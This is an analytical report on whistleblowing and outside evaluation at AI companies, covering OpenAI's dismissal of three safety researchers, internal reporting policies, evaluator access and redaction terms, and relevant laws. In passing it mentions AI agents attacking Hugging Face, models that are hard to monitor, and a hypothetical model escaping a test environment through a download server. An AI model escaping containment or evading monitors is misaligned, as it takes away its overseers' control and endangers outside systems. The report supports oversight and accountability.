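| Did safety concerns play a part? | No | Korbak and Balesni believe so |

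OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't compare the evidence with the rules. If the deleted messages can't be recovered, even OpenAI can't know everything they contained, and the researchers can't use them to clear their names. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be true, since they leave less for a thief to find on a stolen phone, but a company investigating a leak has reason to dislike them because they may erase evidence.

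OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which can protect the people it dismisses as well as the company. That is a fair reason to tell journalists little, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the three nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against it because a letter could become evidence in a lawsuit. Still, without an explanation, the remaining staff can't tell what they need to avoid.

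An honest leak inquiry could also have singled out these three. Suppose one in every 500 messages to outsiders contains a detail that, on a strict reading of the rules, should have stayed inside the company. Someone who sends outsiders 1,000 messages over a summer has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one slip, compared with 1 per cent for an engineer who sends five. Even investigators with no bias against safety work will therefore find slips mostly among people whose job is to work with outside safety groups. But colleagues will notice who lost their jobs, and may be reluctant to work on the next investigation with METR.

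The evidence for retaliation is that the researchers had been pressing for more outside access and against less readable models shortly before OpenAI dismissed them. The Journal reported friction over METR's inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

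OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, and it didn't drop METR, which they had feared it would. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain at all after Altman's promise.

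The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer. On the public evidence, that explanation is at least as plausible as deliberate retaliation. It wouldn't reassure staff much, since they have as much to fear from a careless investigation as from a malicious one.

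*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The representatives also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it would not do so in future. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer.

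### Two earlier dismissals

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She didn't name the others, but two earlier cases raise similar questions.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, as had Izmailov before he moved to reasoning research. As in 2026, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and outsiders did not learn at the time what the two had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

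Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. OpenAI could therefore have fired Aschenbrenner over a real leak, his work on safety, or his ties to the losing side in a power struggle. Former OpenAI employees have also claimed that his complaints about the company's security were part of the reason.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a feature for adult content. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Her case differs from the others because the alleged misconduct did not involve confidential information. An outsider would need to know how she treated her colleagues to judge the accusation, and the company might have to expose those colleagues to show its evidence.

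OpenAI gave a reason other than safety in each case, and the public has seen no proof of it. The dismissals could still be coincidence, however suspicious they look, because safety staff are paid to find problems and almost anyone dismissed from a safety job will have raised a concern at some point. A test for retaliation would be whether OpenAI kept employees who broke the same rule without having raised concerns. If ten product engineers had used Signal for work and received only a warning, Korbak and Balesni would have a much better case, though OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had dismissed several of those engineers too.

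### Pressures short of dismissal

Unclear rules can silence even people who want to follow them. Korbak and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry because it had never handled a similar inquiry. While policies are unsettled, an employee has to guess what she may tell an outsider. She might guess correctly for months and then find that the company has become stricter.

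Anthropic's rule for METR is easier to follow. According to the Journal, Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR's embedded employees except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. OpenAI has since written more explicit terms for its own assessors, but Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they require Apollo Research to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. A tester who wants to describe a problem in private might not approach Apollo on those terms. Wang said in October that she feared employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

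In a dispute over hardware secrets, OpenAI accused Apple of encouraging staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then using the confusion to accuse almost anyone who left of theft. OpenAI called this "a trap", according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple called the claims an attempt to distract from its own lawsuit. Whether or not OpenAI is right about Apple, safety researchers who mix personal and company channels could face the same accusation when they leave.

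A company that controls what its researchers publish can keep findings from the public without firing anyone. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that a departing researcher accused OpenAI of doing this. OpenAI denied it and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. The accusation and the claim of expansion could both be true, because a company can fund more studies and still withhold an awkward one. Checking papers for trade secrets is reasonable, but a researcher who needs publications for her career may choose a topic she expects the company to approve.

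Unvested equity can also keep people quiet, since they normally lose it if they lose their jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left before his equity vested, according to NDTV. His case doesn't show how often equity keeps people silent, because those who stay silent for that reason rarely say so.

Loyalty is harder to separate from self-interest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed. All four had left by the end of May 2024. A letter that nearly everyone signs must put some pressure on the rest, but many employees surely wanted Altman back, and they had money at stake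 in the company's survival.

Staff can also be loyal to colleagues simply because they like them. In their letter, the three dismissed researchers praised their former colleagues and said they would have preferred to stay out of the news. People who feel that way may hesitate to make an accusation that would embarrass their friends.

An employee may also stop raising concerns because earlier ones changed nothing. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a New York Times report that the House Democrats cited. There is no claim that OpenAI punished the two. But a colleague who heard that answer might reasonably conclude that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

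### Staff who speak anyway

Some employees have spoken publicly despite these pressures. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. The three researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signers. Wang also signed, but OpenAI gave the email account as its reason for dismissing her.

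Coxon went further and resigned publicly. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a "holy s—" moment for him, and he left days after it came out. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed pacing. By mid-September, an employee who called for slower development was agreeing with her chief executive, at least in principle.

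Open letters and public resignations show that staff can express alarm about AI in general, but not that they can safely reveal a particular fact about their own company. Wang's statement that "AI development is moving too fast" is an opinion that anyone could hold, whereas the two employees' warning about monitoring described a specific failure in one company's tests. If a regulator had heard that warning at the time, it could have asked for the test records and perhaps prompted the company to fix the failure before the attack.

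Specific facts are also easier to trace than opinions. Suppose 400 employees think their company is moving too fast, but only 12 know that somebody switched off a monitor during a certain test. If a newspaper reports the opinion, investigators have 400 possible sources and little reason to look for one. If it reports the fact, they can interview all 12 in a day. The information most useful to an outsider is therefore often the most dangerous to pass on. Signing a joint letter is also safer because no company can easily dismiss 394 people at once.

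Some staff do pass on internal facts anonymously, and The Information and The New York Times have relied on them for much of their reporting. But when a company disputes an anonymous report, the public may be unable to judge who is right. After Pachocki called the article on Astra "confused", outsiders couldn't tell which part he meant. Even after their dismissal, the three researchers did not describe the disputed designs in their letter. They may have feared a lawsuit or thought the details should stay secret.

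Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, and none of these colleagues has come forward by name, though their anonymity doesn't show whether the fear is widespread or rare. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. David Robinson's essay about OpenAI's culture appeared in the same month, but he had already resigned. Signed criticism from current employees would be better evidence of how free staff feel to speak.

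### The case for strict rules

AI companies have to worry about theft by their own staff. OpenAI alleges that a worker who returned to Apple after six months had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. Apple said its investigation found no confidential OpenAI information. Apple also accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of stealing its secrets, which they deny. These disputes concern devices, but the design of an AI model may be worth more and take up far less space, and a researcher who knows the main idea can take it to a competitor from memory.

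A foreign intelligence service could also pose as a safety organisation or recruit someone who works at one. An employee who sends a document to a trusted friend can't be sure who else will read it, even if both are honest. If the messages then disappear, the company can't find out what it lost or warn the people affected. These are good reasons to require staff to use approved channels and to investigate when they don't.

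Leaks can damage safety as well as profits. Pachocki worried that the attention to Astra's design could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A company that knows a rival has made a technique work can search for it with more confidence, even if the report contains no instructions. The dismissed researchers also complained that the leak had undermined their attempt to negotiate common limits. So people who disagree strongly about the dismissals can still agree that some technical facts should stay secret.

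### A rule that protects secrets and safety reports

A better rule would list what staff must not share without permission, including model weights, source code, unfixed security flaws and the details of new designs. Employees could discuss most other safety matters with named outside evaluators, including how long a test lasted, whether a monitor was running, and whether an executive had overruled the testers. They would use a channel that keeps a record, so they could later prove what they had sent.

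The hardest case is when the design itself is dangerous, as critics feared with Astra. Even then, an employee could often report the design's effect without describing the design. She might write that a monitor caught 90 per cent of misconduct in the old model but catches only 60 per cent in the new one. An evaluator could ask for more tests on that basis, and a competitor would learn that something had changed but not how to copy it. If the figure gave away too much, the company could ask the evaluator to keep it from the public.

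The rule would also need to cover violations. For a first mistake made in good faith, a company could give the employee a written correction and a chance to respond. If someone who has recently raised a safety concern is accused of a serious violation, the company could immediately cut off her access to secret material but keep paying her, and have a reviewer outside her management chain examine the evidence before any dismissal. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could appoint that reviewer. This would help protect the company from further leaks during the review, and the employee would learn exactly what she was accused of.

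Some bad employees would probably file a safety complaint when they expected trouble, to delay their dismissal, and companies could object to a review for that reason. But a few weeks' pay for a handful of people is a small cost for a company of OpenAI's size, and the reviewer could still approve the dismissal if the evidence was good. The review would also help the company. If an independent reviewer had examined the Signal chats and the email account before 1 October and confirmed that the three broke clear rules, OpenAI's staff would have had much less reason to fear that they could be next.

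## Where can an employee take a safety concern, and do the channels work?

An OpenAI employee who is worried about a model can tell her manager, the company's compliance team, an anonymous hotline or a government agency. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies. Since October 2026, Anthropic's staff have also been able to talk to outside evaluators working inside the company, and OpenAI agreed to a more limited version of this arrangement in November. Little is public about the reports employees make or what becomes of them, so it is hard to say how well these routes work.

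### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

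The signatories made four demands. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It should give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. Finally, it should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

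The fourth demand goes furthest because it covers confidential information. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the general objection that executives have reason to fear letting staff freely release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A researcher who thinks a new model design is dangerous might publish the design, which would hurt her company and help anyone wanting to copy it. The signatories tried to prevent this by asking people to use an adequate internal process first, if one exists, and to avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily.

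However, the demand doesn't define when a process has failed. Suppose an employee reports a concern in March, and in April the company says it has investigated and disagrees. She may think the process failed, while her managers think it worked. Letting her decide would allow any sufficiently alarmed employee to disclose company secrets once she lost patience, while letting the managers decide would make the protection worthless, because they could always say the process had worked. The demand would be easier to accept if it set conditions that a third person could check, such as a missed deadline or a report that never reached the board.

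OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had introduced the hotline two months earlier, in April 2024, according to its web page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*. The signatories wanted a direct route to the board and to outsiders, which went beyond a hotline run by the company.

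In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar staff from reporting to regulators. That October, it became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns.

### How OpenAI handles a report

The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), took effect in January and separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, such as by fraud or harassment. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, for example because of a gap in testing or an inadequate safeguard.

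OpenAI has a formal process for investigating reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless there are special circumstances. OpenAI may also inform the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

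OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary meetings first, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who wants a concern to get more attention can go to the Compliance team, either openly or through the hotline. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI stresses that this process isn't a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for it.

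In the hypothetical case of the tester whose team wanted a three-week delay because nobody had tested the monitor, Compliance would ask whether the chief executive knew the monitor was untested when he approved the launch. If he didn't, the channel could be very useful, because he might change his mind. If he did, Compliance could close the matter, since the right person had decided with the right facts. The channel can therefore fix a failure of communication, but it offers little to someone who thinks a fully informed chief executive decided wrongly.

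OpenAI can reasonably argue that a compliance officer cannot judge whether a monitor is good enough, and that a company would release nothing if every overruled researcher could reopen the decision. But the board can overrule the chief executive, and under this policy Compliance decides whether the board hears about the tester's concern. The *Right to Warn* signatories had asked for a direct route to the board.

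It can also be unclear which of the two categories a problem belongs in. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a colleague skipped a required test may not know whether he did it on purpose. She can expect an investigator and an answer within a month if she reports it as deliberate, but she may get neither if she reports only what she knows.

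Even a month can be too long to wait for an answer. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity, and began launching it 27 days later. Someone who filed a report on the day of the announcement could have received a first substantive answer after customers had the model, even if OpenAI had met its 30-day target for misconduct reports.

The hotline protects people who use it. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify them, and they can answer an investigator's questions without giving their names. This helps less when only a few people know the fact being reported, because the content of the report then reveals who made it. OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need it, but its promise not to reveal a person's identity without consent appears only in the appendix for the European Union.

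Employees may report to any government body without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. This permission does not cover journalists or nonprofit groups, and OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It also lists the use of unauthorised communication channels, which came up in the dismissals of October 2026.

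The European appendix describes broader protection. It says the law may protect someone who goes public if the company or an authority failed to act in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger, or if going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. These conditions are close to the letter's fourth demand, and they partly answer when a process has failed. The policy contains no equivalent for OpenAI's staff in San Francisco.

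OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Some exclusion is necessary, because otherwise an employee who had filed a report could never receive a poor review. But a resentful manager could exploit it by giving an undeserved poor review, which is one of the easiest punishments to disguise.

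The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI especially welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because reports had previously gone through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. It also praised the new deadlines, though OpenAI specifies them only for misconduct.

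AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, but found serious gaps. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy has no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders and no explanation of how independent Compliance is from them. The promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report has to rely on the written policy.

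### Anthropic's policy, and the companies that publish less

In late 2025 Anthropic still kept its whistleblowing policy private. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the company had publicly named its three main reporting channels. Anthropic then published a policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that were still unpublished when AIWI reviewed the new one.

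Reports go through a tool run by an outside company, NAVEX, and by default reach the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to an Anthropic employee, people can use the link from a private device, even after leaving the company, and return with a password to add documents or answer questions. AIWI thought that research partners and evaluation organisations could probably use the channel too.

The officer is well placed to understand a report, but he is a poor choice to receive one about a deployment he helped to approve. According to Anthropic's update log, the company revised its reporting policy in early 2026 to add more channels and to let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option could help an employee who is unsure of what she has seen and doesn't want to begin with an accusation.

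A channel for reporting breaches covers only the commitments a company has made. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, it also reduced what an employee could report as a breach. An employee who thinks the scaling policy itself has become too weak has a serious safety concern but no violation to report. OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns would cover this, even if the review is informal.

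| Company | Published policy | Who receives a safety report | Anonymous route | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers misconduct and AI safety | Compliance | Yes | Allowed without notice to the company |
| Anthropic | Covers breaches of the scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, by default | Yes | Protected, according to its 2025 survey answers |
| Google DeepMind | None by January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
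| Meta | None by January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | None by January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Not covered in AIWI's comparison | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A company marked "Unknown" may still have a channel. Google told reporters in November 2026 that its staff had internal ways to raise concerns. In the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI appears to have answered that it had a policy but kept it private. An unpublished policy could be excellent, and the employees it covers can presumably read it. AIWI doubts that the private policies are stronger than OpenAI's, because a company with a good policy would probably want to show it. That is a plausible guess, but AIWI hasn't seen the policies.

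Publishing a policy takes a company very little effort. It helps a researcher with several job offers compare what would happen at each one if she had to report something, and it lets outsiders notice if the company later weakens its rules.

### Do people use internal channels, and does it hurt them?

In other industries, people who report to the authorities have usually tried their employer first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays awards to people whose information leads to successful cases. Three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to address the problem inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*.

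The share of SEC informants who first reported internally doesn't show how often internal channels fail, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC. Suppose 1,000 employees each report a violation internally and their companies fix 900 of the problems. Of the remaining 100 employees, 75 go to the SEC, and another 25 people go there without telling their employers. Three-quarters of the SEC's informants will have reported internally first, even though companies fixed 90% of the problems reported to them. The share would be the same if the companies had fixed only 100 problems and the same 75 people had gone to the SEC.

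Most of these award recipients went to their employers first, which weakens the idea that whistleblowers rush to the authorities or the press. Some public cases at AI companies fit this pattern. Andreas Kirsch complained formally to Google in September 2026 about the ban on criticism in his contract, before posting the clause publicly the following month. Two OpenAI employees raised their worries about monitoring with executives months before the attack on Hugging Face.

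AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the statistic it cites is not enough to show this. Research by Kohn and others found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone reports internally, however, nearly all victims of retaliation will have done so, whether or not it is riskier. Suppose 950 people report internally, 50 go directly to a regulator, and 4 per cent of each group suffers retaliation. There would be 38 internal cases and 2 external ones, so 95 per cent of the cases would be internal even though the two routes were equally risky.

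The research does show that using the approved channel doesn't make a person safe. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious, which seems right whatever the relative risks are. It also passes on a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

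The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and how willing its staff are to report them, so a board that sees only the total can't tell how much each contributes.

The number of concerns employees report doesn't show how many safety problems a company has. Suppose one company has 100 problems in a year and its employees report 60, while a rival has 80 and its employees report only 8. The rival's directors might be reassured by the low number of reports, but they don't know about 72 problems, compared with 40 at the first company. If the first company then dismissed a well-known safety researcher, and its nervous staff reported only 20 of the next year's 100 problems, its executives could announce that concerns had fallen by two-thirds even though the company was no safer.

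A rising number of reports isn't always good news, since the company may have more problems. Directors would need other figures to interpret the increase, such as how many reports turned out to be right, how many were anonymous, and how many serious problems first became known in some other way. They would learn more about the channel from one problem that staff had known about for weeks before the company read about it in a newspaper than from 50 routine reports. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about measuring how the channel performs, or about regular reports on it to the board, employees or the public.

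Evidence about fraud also has limits when the concern is about AI. An investigator can eventually establish whether an invoice was false. But a tester who thinks that a model has become harder to monitor, and that three weeks of testing isn't enough, could be right about the risk even if nothing goes wrong. A company that judged its reporting channel by the share of reports it could prove would undervalue such warnings.

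The harm may also come too quickly for the usual remedies. A regulator can fine a company for fraud years later and perhaps recover some of the money, but it can't recall the weights of a dangerous model. And many AI risks break no law, as the *Right to Warn* signatories pointed out, so the authority an employee contacts may have no power to act. Employees who see lawful risks therefore need someone who can quickly assess a technical warning on its merits.

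### Taking a concern to an outside evaluator

Employees can sometimes take a safety concern to third-party evaluators. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who study alignment.

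Suppose the tester with the untested monitor worked at Anthropic and told someone on the METR team about it. The evaluator could look up the monitor's records, try the monitor on the behaviour she had seen, and ask the engineers about it as part of a general review, without mentioning her. If the monitor missed half the cases, METR would have its own evidence of the problem. The tester's manager could do some of this, but he depends on the same executives for his budget and promotion, and he can't publish the result.

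A manager may also be able to order a new test or delay a launch, which an evaluator can't do. Evaluators come to answer their own research questions, and nobody has appointed them to handle complaints. They may not have time to follow up a concern outside their subject, and they can't protect an employee whose bosses work out that she talked to them.

Anthropic does not give even METR access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, meaning a model's internal design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Excluding architecture is understandable because it is among the company's most valuable secrets, but the dispute over Astra's unreadable reasoning was largely about a new design. An Anthropic employee with a similar worry could probably describe the design's effects to METR but not the design itself.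 Excluding privileged material could also matter if lawyers run an internal investigation, because the company might then claim privilege over much of what they find.

OpenAI's arrangements give employees fewer opportunities to talk to evaluators. NPR reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations OpenAI admitted in November seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, can't talk freely to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

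These engagements are also brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo's lasts four months. An employee who discovers a problem after the evaluators have left has only Compliance and the hotline. If AI companies want employees to be able to take concerns to evaluators, at least one evaluation organisation needs to stay permanently, and staff need to know they can approach it in private.

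### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators' main power is to publish their findings, so the terms for redactions matter as much as access. OpenAI's earlier work with METR and Redwood Research shows the risk of weak redaction terms.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood said they also changed the report's structure, wording and emphasis in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they cut nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

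The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood both defended the findings and spoke well of the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. So a company can influence a report without having a veto, because the evaluators hope that it and its competitors will invite them again. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing this, since readers could not otherwise have known.

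The terms were stricter for a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected more transparency in future.

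METR had better terms when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received the full report and publicly assessed the redactions, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). Unlike the summary from OpenAI's pilot, such a review lets readers know that something is missing and gives them an informed opinion on whether it matters.

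According to people familiar with the talks before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, but Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

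Anthropic now offers evaluators three levels of access. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation at the highest level. It too must accept certain redactions, but it can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

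Apollo won a similar right at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing a cooling-off period. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms it or independent evidence supports it. If only a few people know about a concern, the evidence may be in documents that Apollo has no right to see.

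The companies have reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who learns one laboratory's methods could carry them to another, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The parties discussed having company employees observe evaluators at work, which would make theft harder but would also make it nearly impossible for a nervous employee to speak to an evaluator alone. They also discussed a ban on working at two laboratories at once, which would protect secrets without preventing those private conversations.

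More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation. METR has proposed private interviews with staff. These would help an employee who is hesitant to raise a concern most, because she wouldn't have to seek out an evaluator. If METR routinely interviewed 40 people from several teams, her manager couldn't tell from her name on the list whether she had raised a concern.

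Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR's daily work is similar, but it has less power because it is inside Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't send its inspectors away for a report it disliked. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust received the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. If the trust could also veto an evaluator's removal, METR would have less reason to worry that what it publishes could keep it from being invited back.

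## Which laws protect an AI employee who gives a warning?

Whether the law protects an AI employee depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. In most of the United States, a private company can generally dismiss someone for warning about a danger unless she can point to a broken law. New York and Britain protect some warnings about dangers that break no law, and California protects a narrower set. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. An employee who talks to a newspaper has the least legal protection almost everywhere.

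### Dangers that break no law

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, after a disaster. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the financial crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers in the AI industry. Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff at listed companies such as Microsoft, but only if their report involves securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Another federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government.

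A sensible reason to require a violation is that a judge can compare what the company did with a written rule, whereas competent engineers can disagree for months about whether something is dangerous. The requirement works tolerably well in an old industry like aviation, where regulators have written rules for most of the known dangers. AI has few such rules, so the requirement leaves many of the most important warnings unprotected.

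A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. An engineer builds the closed environments where her company tests how well its models can hack. She discovers that a server the models use to download software would also let them reach outside systems. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model will escape this way during the next large test. She tells her manager in the first week, a regulator in the third and a newspaper in the sixth, and the company could dismiss her after any of these steps.

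Sayidali and colleagues imagine nearly the same case, in which an OpenAI employee foresees the attack on Hugging Face and warns a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would protect that employee.

### The engineer in California

If the engineer works in San Francisco, two state laws could help her. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It doesn't protect contractors, or warnings about dangers that are lawful. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, added protection for warnings about catastrophic risk, but only when they come from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

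The engineer probably qualifies, because her job is to keep models contained. Who else qualifies is less clear. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that the phrase could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, so a product engineer who noticed the same hole might learn whether SB 53 covered her only after she had lost her job and sued.

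The danger must also be large enough to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

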